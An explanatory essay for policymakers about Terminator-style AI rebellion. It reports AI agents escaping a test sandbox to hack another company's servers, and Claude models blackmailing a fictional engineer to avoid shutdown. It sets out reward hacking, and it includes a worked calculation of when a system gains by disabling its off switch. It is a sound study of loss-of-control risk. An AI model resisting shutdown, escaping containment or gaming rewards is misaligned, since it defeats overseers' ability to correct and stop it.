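# How policymakers without technical training should reason about Terminator-style AI rebellion scenarios

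## The Terminator story and the officials who must respond to it

*The Terminator* is a 1984 film, written and directed by James Cameron, in which a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. It is among the best-known stories of machine rebellion, the fictional scenario in which machines become hostile to people and deliberately turn on them. In July 2026, *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press story, used the film's plot to explain a break-in to readers. An AI system at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. The story also reported that 22 July 2026 had been nicknamed "Skynet Day".

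According to Fortune (2026), the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI disclosed it on the 21st, so "Skynet Day" marks the disclosure rather than the event. The nickname still spread. It appears in the title of an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), which dates the break-in itself to 22 July. Kellman and Bahr were more careful in the article than the headline suggests. They wrote that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand", and that by legend the idea came to Cameron in a fever dream, which is a poor basis for calling it a forecast.

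Politicians tend to mention the plot without retelling it. The fullest version is a short speech in the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, reproduced in Slow Boring's newsletter essay *The case for Terminator analogies*. A computer company, Cyberdyne, becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems. Its computers fly stealth bombers without crews, and the bombers keep a perfect record. Legislators pass the Skynet funding bill, which is their only part in the story. The system goes online on 4 August 1997, and humans no longer make strategic defence decisions. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate". At 2:14 in the morning on 29 August it becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Skynet responds by launching its missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Three billion people die.

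In the first film, the machines have a different motive. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that the defence computers, "trusted to run it all", came to see every human as a threat and decided on extermination in a microsecond. He mentions no attempt to switch anything off. The killer androids and the time travel, which take up most of the screen time in both films, come after the war.

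In government, the word "Terminator" can mean two things. In 2016, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He was thinking of the android, a weapon that could decide to kill and then do it before people had agreed on any rules. Ten years later, Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described a Senate grappling with "Terminator" fears. Those fears were of Skynet, meaning software that escapes its makers' control. An arms-control treaty might deal with Selva's problem without addressing the senators' fears.

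### Some terms

Skynet learns, and so, in a plainer sense, do the AI systems that officials have to deal with. Engineers write the instructions for ordinary software, so when a program misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A modern AI model has no such line because its developers train it instead. They begin with a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units arranged in layers, with a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection between them. During training, they feed the network examples, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next output should be a little better. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

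The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, divides training into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Nobody writes down at either stage how the finished model will behave in each situation it may meet, and developers cannot fully predict or control the result. If a model misbehaves, its developer cannot show a minister the line of code responsible, because no such line exists. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which helps to explain why officials keep hearing the same few company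 names. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers.

A simple chatbot answers a question and stops. An AI agent carries out a task through many steps that it chooses itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window programmers use to operate a computer). The same model may run both. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory and access to the tools. A user can then ask for a piece of software or an online purchase and leave the agent to work out how, with much less supervision. The harm a mistake can do depends a good deal on what people have connected the agent to.

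Developers and outside testers run evaluations before and after a model's release to systematically assess what it can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it might have. Some evaluations test for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. Testers therefore often run the model in a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to isolate it, for example by limiting its internet access or the files it can open. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 got out of their sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation.

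Misalignment is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a location instead of to the coin, and nobody could have known this from its score during training. In another experiment, human graders gave AI systems feedback on their answers. The systems got better at convincing the graders that their answers were right, but not at answering correctly, because the reward measured the graders' approval rather than correctness. Neither case of misalignment harmed anyone, so an official can't tell from the word alone how serious a problem is.

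Loss of control is a much narrower term. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Both conditions must hold, so an agent that does something its developer never wanted does not meet the definition if the developer then stops it without much difficulty. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but someone could also cause it deliberately by building or instructing a system to escape oversight. Bengio and colleagues use a separate term, passive loss of control, for a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI systems that human control weakens, even though no system has worked to undermine it.

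### The official's problem

An official can learn these words in an afternoon, but most legislators, ministers and civil servants have no training that would help them judge whether loss of control is likely. Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers and the public also know little about how developers build, test and protect most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on "Rogue AI" on 30 September 2026, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim, raised the problem that nobody in government knows how many accidents there have been, since many may never become public.

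At the hearing, officials got testimony in place of such knowledge. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and added, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." A warning shot here is an incident that does limited harm and shows that a larger one is possible. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told the same senators that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and opening them to less skilled people, though it was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack. Gaudette's example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker's AI system tried thousands of password combinations and failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

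The two witnesses did not contradict each other. But a senator who followed only Hobbhahn's advice would write a law about how companies test and monitor their models, and one who followed only Gaudette's would send money and staff to small utilities.

The senators also had no way to check some of the answers during the hearing. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that a year earlier researchers had already seen a model reason in something that was not entirely English.

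Experts also disagree openly. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." *‘AI could kill all humans’* (Reuters, 2026), which took its headline from the remark, described lawmakers who seldom enter such debates calling for new rules. Yet Bengio and colleagues record that other experts find such a catastrophe implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Both sides include well-credentialed experts, so a legislator cannot settle the disagreement by comparing credentials.

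Officials must also consider foreign rivalry. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, told the September hearing that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing AI development at home could give China an advantage if it did not slow down too. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, was sure China would not slow down. Gallego doubted that a government which so tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. This dispute is about Chinese politics, on which the computer scientists testifying had no special authority.

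Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three rival bills before Congress in mid-September, none with a timetable for a vote. But a vote can come with little warning. On 16 September Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring AI companies to build in an emergency shut-off. He used a procedure called unanimous consent, under which a bill passes unless a senator objects, so any senator with doubts had to decide on the spot whether to voice them. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected, which blocked the bill.

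Policymakers may also have limited time to act, although nobody can say how much. Hobbhahn told the senators that frontier developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, after which models might take a growing part in building their successors. Congress usually moves more slowly. Three years before Kennedy's attempt, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to sketch a plan for AI. According to Fox News, Congress had since passed no guardrails on its development.

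An official in this position can err by ignoring a real danger or by acting on an imaginary one. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. Evidence about AI risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess, while the systems improve quickly. Governments that act early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. A legislature cannot avoid the choice by postponing its vote, because postponing is a decision to wait.

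Both attitudes have supporters in Washington. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a kill-switch bill in the House of Representatives. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu calling such a switch "imperative". Senator Bernie Sanders went further on 23 September with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

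The day after Paul stopped Kennedy's bill, Lower (2026), in *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* on the conservative site RedState, described Republican leaders as dismissing AI fearmongering as a political hoax. Paul's own objection was milder. He told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor without first hearing from the people who work in it. A person can hold that view and still believe the danger is real. The split does not follow party lines very closely. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described a third, Josh Hawley, as at odds with much of the party and with the White House for wanting new AI rules.

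Politicians sometimes refer to the Terminator films when they discuss AI. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a campaign page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes an American politician who in the summer of 2025 refused to vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". The measure would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, how real the possibility was that machines would take over the world as in the Terminator movies. According to the Tribune News Service, Musk answered that it was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. By September 2026 Cruz was talking on television about legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" and about a bill in progress with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

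## Where the film and the technical argument agree and where they differ

Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI dislike comparisons with *The Terminator*, and so do many who think the worry is nonsense. They usually object to parts of the films that the technical argument does not rely on, so it helps to check each part of the Skynet story separately.

### The parts of the Skynet story

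The plot of *Terminator 2* depends on Skynet becoming self-aware, but the technical argument does not require consciousness. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that an AI system might need to escape control, such as deceiving people, carrying out long plans and evading oversight. They define each ability by what a system observably does, and say they make no assumption about whether AI systems are conscious. One ability on the list, "situational awareness", means only that a system can use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested, though an official might mistake it for Skynet's awakening. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, is one of the best-known people warning about powerful AI. Yet he told the journalist Danny Fortson that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious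 machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea where to start.

Hatred is just as unnecessary, and the films contain less of it than people remember. The journalist Kelsey Piper complained on a podcast about science fiction in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the films' dialogue and found self-protection but no loathing. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, whose machine villain calls humanity a plague.

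Skynet becomes self-aware only 25 days after it goes online. Some researchers expect something similarly quick. skluug associates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on AI risk, with a scenario in which a single system soon becomes able to endanger humanity. Russell told Fortson that the advance would be gradual, with no "big bang". The speed affects how much warning a government would get, but the technical argument doesn't depend on a sudden awakening.

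The technical argument does not depend on humanoid robots. A BBC article reassured readers that AI systems were a long way from being able to control a body. Matt Yglesias, writing in Slow Boring, called this a red herring because Skynet does its worst damage by launching missiles. OpenAI's agents also had no bodies when they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

The film's missiles represent the means to do serious harm, which the technical argument also requires. Bengio and colleagues identify three relevant features of a system's surroundings: how critical the things it deals with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A computer in charge of nuclear weapons would rank high on all three. So might one that runs a power grid or a large data centre, while a customer service chatbot would not. Governments have more say over these features than over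 any other part of the scenario, at least in their own systems.

The technical argument depends on AI systems resisting being switched off. If they always let people stop and correct them, most mistakes in their training would be repairable. The systems in the film and in the argument resist for similar reasons, since neither could continue what it was doing after being switched off.

### From capable systems to unintended goals

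The worry is older than the film. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of computing, all raised some form of it decades before 1984. The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and has six claims, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out before attacking two of them. In slightly simpler form, the argument runs:

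1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intended.
3. For many different goals, it is useful to have access and resources and to keep running.
4. People may fail to notice or correct the problem in time.
5. The result could be irreversible.

Companies have an obvious reason to build goal-pursuing systems, since software that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour (Tarsney 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). The leading sceptic about current designs is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. In LeCun and Manyika's published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that today's systems do not come close to animals in planning or in understanding the physical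 world. But he also says that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match humans in every domain. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks this could happen within five to ten years, probably with a different design. His objection therefore concerns which designs will succeed and how soon, so an official who accepts it has more time to prepare but can't conclude that such systems will never exist.

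Judgements about what current systems cannot do also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents lost track of long tasks and could not work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. They also noted that the length of the tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Hugging Face break-in happened five months after they published.

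The claim about training rests on two kinds of failure. In reward hacking, a system finds a way to score well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Thorstad cites an agent whose developers rewarded it for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It learned to put a bucket over its head, so that it saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. The other failure is goal misgeneralisation, as with the game-playing agent that went to the coin's old spot. Similarly, another agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

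These are toy systems, and Thorstad argues that they tell us little about a language model that has learned from text on nearly every subject. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, and it refused on the grounds that a cure is supposed to spare people harm. The degree of misalignment also matters. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that should worry anyone. The argument requires systems that give very little weight to people losing control of their future, or that value some other goal enough to outweigh it. According to Thorstad, no known case of goal misgeneralisation is nearly that severe.

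The usual answer is that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. GPT-4o's reply shows that the model could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described it. It is weaker evidence about what an agent will do many steps into a task when a shortcut would earn a higher score. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get, so greater understanding does not by itself solve the problem. They also found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour under questioning less informative. Still, the bucket example is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the doubters are right that nobody has shown how often training would produce a system that would cause one.

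The researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of that gap with mathematics. They assumed that training settles how a system behaves only in situations it has already met, and that every goal consistent with that training is equally likely. In a new situation where the system can shut down or carry on, swapping the values of two outcomes turns any goal that favours shutting down into one that favours carrying on. The more ways there are to carry on, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutting down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. In Thorstad's example, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either, although it is new to them. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, if imperfectly,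 so the theorem describes a learner much less competent than they are.

### Why a system might resist being switched off

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. The two went together among our ancestors, because intelligence helped violent primates rise in the group and reproduce. Some other animals are intelligent without seeking dominance, such as female orangutans, which are mostly solitary. On this view, Skynet has a motive that only an evolved creature would have, because AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

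The article led to a long argument on Facebook, which the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Russell replied that a machine needs no survival instinct to protect itself. His example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, pressing the button is part of the best plan for getting the coffee. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with almost any aim. Bostrom claims that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

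Suppose a system values only finishing its task, and scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 10% chance that someone will stop it first, so its expected score is 0.90 if it leaves its off switch alone. If it disables the switch, it loses 0.01 points but is sure to finish, so it scores 0.99. Disabling the switch therefore gains it 0.09, though the calculation includes no fear, malice or wish to live. With the task worth 1, disabling the switch gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being stopped is greater than the points lost by disabling it.

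The answer depends on the assumptions. The figures below are invented, but each row corresponds to a point someone has made in the debate.

| What is assumed | Score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables the switch | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disable |
| People catch 20% of attempts and then always stop the system | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leave |
| The system counts interfering with the switch as a loss of 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.69 | Leave |
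| The same loss of 0.30, but the task is worth 10 | 9.00 | 9.69 | Disable |
| People stop the system only when finishing would do harm, which the system counts as −5 | 0.90 | 0.39 | Leave |

Zador raised the risk of getting caught as an objection. He wrote that unless the robot is all-powerful, attacking people invites retaliation, so an attack is seldom its best plan. This risk protects people only as long as they are good at detecting the robot's attempts. If they detect 5% of attempts instead of 20%, disabling the switch scores 0.94 and is again the better option.

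LeCun's preferred remedy was to put safeguards into the objective. A system trained to value being correctable would count interfering with its off switch as a loss, and in the table a loss of 0.30 is enough to deter it. Researchers call such a system corrigible. Under the definition by Nate Soares and colleagues that Thorstad quotes, a corrigible system tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. But a fixed penalty that works for a small task fails when the task is worth ten times as much. Developers would have to make the penalty grow with the stakes or replace it with a rule that nothing can outweigh. They would also have to train the system to follow it reliably, which, according to the argument, they may not be able to do.

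The last row comes from Thorstad, who points out that people seldom shut down a useful machine for no reason, so a system that cares about harm should take a request to stop as a sign that carrying on would be harmful. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proved a general version of the switch-off result, but his proof assumed that the system does not mind whether it has tampered with its switch, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad gives the example of a dog with something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would rather eat it, but when its owner says "drop it", the dog would rather obey. This is a good objection to the claim that any capable system will resist. It does not apply to a system that values only its task, since harm to people is irrelevant to that system.

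Carissa Cullen and colleagues have tried another approach, training agents to have no preference between long and short runs, so that they gain nothing by staying on. But in a simple game where pressing a button gives more time to collect coins, such an agent will often pass up the extra time, however many coins it would bring. Thorstad calls this kind of lost performance a safety tax and doubts that the evidence so far of resistance to shutdown justifies it.

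A broader objection is that agents often don't do what would help them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest. Most people want a salary, few would commit a robbery for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that would go as far as trying to rule the world. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has argued that agents with randomly chosen desires would only be biased towards particular choices, not guaranteed to make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that if a goal takes time, stopping the agent early sets the goal back by definition. That gives the system a reason to resist, but it might have stronger reasons not to.

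Tarsney takes a middle position. Power is useful for most goals in a mathematically precise sense, but in many situations nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If this is right, instrumental convergence helps little in predicting how a weak system will behave and more in predicting how a very strong one will, so tests on weak systems may not settle whether strong ones would seek power.

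### Noticing in time and undoing the damage

Even a system that would resist correction is harmless if people catch it early, and LeCun thinks they will. In the 2019 debate he compared the worry to warning that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave the brakes out. He said designers would change an objective that turned out badly, as Facebook had done when it stopped maximising clicks. He also proposed a second machine built only to neutralise the first, and said it would win because specialised machines beat general ones.

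Russell replied that in the Facebook example, a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and had corrected it only after the side effects appeared. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, said that one network set to judge another tends to be biased, so the defender machine would need much more research. He thought the two sides might be disagreeing mainly about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not, given what the other 0.1% could mean. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" over the past year.

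LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he blames the year's rogue-agent incidents on leaky sandboxes, the restricted environments meant to contain the agents. If he is right, the remedy is better containment, which is ordinary engineering. But the sandboxes failed even though the people who built them had every reason to want them to work, so his explanation can also support the claim that people may fail to correct a problem in time.

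It is harder to argue about whether the damage would be permanent, because there is no example to examine. LeCun held in 2019 that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be designed as one, and that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI develops step by step in many fields, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly and take over. Thorstad notes that a catastrophe would also prevent a system from achieving most of the goals it might have. For example, a machine built to run a factory would do badly if its suppliers and customers disappeared.

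Russell's counterexample was climate change, which nobody designed. Fossil-fuel companies pursued profit, foresaw the warming decades ago and, in his telling, outwitted everyone else. But companies are made of people and answer to courts, so they are an imperfect model for software. The point about physical attack is weaker if a system can copy itself to many places. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that models could not reliably complete the steps this requires, such as passing identity checks to rent computers, though the relevant skills were improving. A system also has reason to protect its suppliers only while it needs them.

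### Whether the comparison is fair

Some people who are alarmed about AI and some who doubt the alarm object to the Terminator comparison. Russell told Fortson that he gives interviews only on condition that nobody illustrates them with a Terminator. Yudkowsky has complained about journalists who put its picture on every article. Piper thought that such films had damaged work on AI risk by making it look ridiculous. Among the doubters, Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, told the BBC that the scenario in the films was "not going to happen". The BBC article compared the films' effect with what *Jaws* did for sharks. Zador and LeCun complained in Scientific American that the Terminator draws attention away from dangers they consider far more likely, including AI weapons, lost jobs and rising inequality.

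skluug thinks the alarmed are mostly embarrassed. The case for concern, in this telling, has two steps: AI may become more powerful than people, and it may not share their goals. Those are also the premises of the film. To deny the likeness and then describe machines wiping out humanity will confuse an audience or make it suspicious. Yglesias agrees in Slow Boring, on the condition that speakers make clear they mean Skynet and not the android with the shotgun. He also thinks that the films get the politics right. The heroes of *Terminator 2* destroy the research behind Skynet, and the third film reveals that they only delayed it, because rival armed forces had every reason to keep going.

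Critics and defenders of the Terminator comparison disagree less than they appear to. Critics mostly object to the androids and the machines' supposed hatred, and defenders are happy to drop both. skluug also concedes that the films barely portray superintelligence. People and machines fight on fairly even terms, presumably because the plot requires it, so the danger that some researchers have in mind is worse than the one on screen. The defenders read the script more accurately on why Skynet resists shutdown. The comparison fails more seriously when an official assumes that a Skynet-style rebellion is the only way people could lose control of AI.

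### Losing control without a rebellion

Suppose a welfare ministry lets an AI system draft its decisions on claims. The drafts are good, so caseworkers gradually stop reading them closely. The ministry leaves posts unfilled, and ten years later none of its staff can process claims by hand. The minister can still switch the system off, but payments would stop that week. The system has not resisted or deceived anyone, and every step made sense to the people who took it.

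Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, and the Terminator films do not show it. *Terminator 2* comes close when people hand over strategic defence to Skynet, but Skynet then becomes self-aware and the story turns into a rebellion, with an enemy and a date on which it began. The ministry's loss of control would have no such date, and an emergency shut-off of the kind in the bills before Congress would not help much, because the hard part would be doing without the system.

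The journalist Dylan Matthews made a similar point in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the Terminator. In one of the two scenarios he drew from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people come to rely on AI systems that seek influence, the systems fail, and society breaks down. skluug objects that Matthews made this scenario too gentle by taking "influence" to mean persuasion, when Christiano meant control over resources in general, including the military. Dependence and rebellion can therefore be stages of the same scenario, since systems that people cannot do without are also well placed to resist correction.

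LeCun answers such worries by arguing that societies have long managed entities more powerful than any individual, such as companies and governments, by changing the laws that govern them. In the 2019 debate, he expected machines to be easier to manage than people because engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly. He admitted that the control of companies and governments "occasionally fails", and considered such failures a more immediate threat to humanity than AI. Bengio replied that the failures had been limited and local while the agents were weak. He argued that as agents gain power, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

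## What a film can and cannot tell an official

A film's resemblance to a technical argument about AI does not show whether the danger is real. People often say that we have seen how this ends, or that it is just science fiction. Both responses treat the existence of rebellion films as evidence, but a short calculation shows that it is weak evidence.

### The films as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

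Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI, or odds of 1 to 9. If the danger is real, the chance that studios would have made films about machine rebellion by now might be 99%. If it isn't, the chance might still be 98%, because studios want compelling villains either way. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second, about 1.01, so the films should raise the minister's estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. Evidence ten times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would have raised it to 53%.

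These figures are invented, but the ratio is probably close to 1. Stories need conflict, and machines make good opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* quotes Nick Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction might be more likely than a war against robots, but it would be dull to watch. Karel Čapek wrote the play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill every human being but one, in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer. He can't have been responding to evidence about how AI systems behave.

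Calling AI rebellion "just science fiction" does not show that the danger is unreal. The films would count as evidence against it only if studios were less likely to make them in a world where the danger was real, and it is hard to see why they would be. An article on AI regulation in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, ended with the line "Science fiction is no foundation for serious policymaking." That is good advice about where to look for evidence, but the evidence could still show that the danger is real. H. G. Wells wrote about invading Martians in 1898 and atomic bombs in 1914, and nobody could have told from the novels which of the two to prepare for.

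Some screenwriters consult experts, so their films may contain real information. But an official can ask those experts directly, without guessing which scenes the writer made up.

### Why a vivid scenario seems likely

A film can influence people's judgment even though few would say they believe it. One way this happens is through what psychologists call the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This usually works because common things are easy to remember, but it works badly for events that many people have seen in films and that have never happened.

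*Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, says Yudkowsky coined its title phrase in a 2003 talk. The phrase means drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. Yudkowsky notes that people treat *The Terminator* as a historical case rather than a prophecy. Nobody who had seen the films hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. Yet people told about a very intelligent AI will ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the tone they might use to ask about a war on another planet.

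Experts also reason from fictional examples. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, notes that human history offers few examples of world-ending events, particularly ones caused by a new technology, so people turn to fiction instead. An official who does the same will probably overrate the dangers that films show and underrate those they don't. For example, films are unlikely to show a welfare ministry whose staff slowly forget how to process claims without its AI system, so that danger is harder to keep in mind.

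Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen, because every detail has to come true. Judging the detailed version more likely than the plain one is called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found it among professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break would follow. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first group's question covered a break for any reason, including an invasion.

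The Skynet story has many such details. If five of them each had a 50% chance of coming true, independently of the others, the chance of all five coming true would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. An official could reasonably dismiss that particular story.

The claim that people will lose control of AI by some route is broader than the claim that they will lose it by a particular route, because any one route is enough. If there are ten independent routes with a 3% chance each, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 26%. The total depends on how the routes are related. If no two could happen together, it would be 30%. If all ten depended on the same unlikely breakthrough, and either all of them happened or none did, it would be only 3%. So a long list of routes is not alarming in itself, and an official should ask what they have in common.

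Doubters can fairly apply the same arithmetic to the technical argument, which also has several steps that must all hold. Five steps at 50% each again give about 3%, and five at 80% each give about 33%. Defenders can answer that each step is a broad claim rather than a detail, that the steps tend to hold or fail together, and that splitting any argument into more steps can make its conclusion look improbable. The official should therefore ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones hold.

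A film also affects which possibilities people discuss. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.*, as if those were the only choices. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Similarly, if the first question at a hearing is about Terminators, the witnesses spend their time explaining that they don't expect androids, and may never get to the dangers they do expect.

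### When stories reach the machines

The likelihood ratio calculation assumed that the films don't affect the danger, which may not be quite true. Developers pre-train models on text that includes stories in which AI systems turn on people, and a model could learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave when someone threatens to switch it off.

In earlier tests, AI models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, examines why Claude behaved this way. It concludes that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, which did not prepare it to act as an agent. The researchers suspect that Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what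 it had learned about AI characters in pre-training. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then had a model write new stories in which AI characters behaved well, and trained experimental versions of Claude on them. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on the stories together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Compared with training on the documents alone, adding about 12,000 stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.

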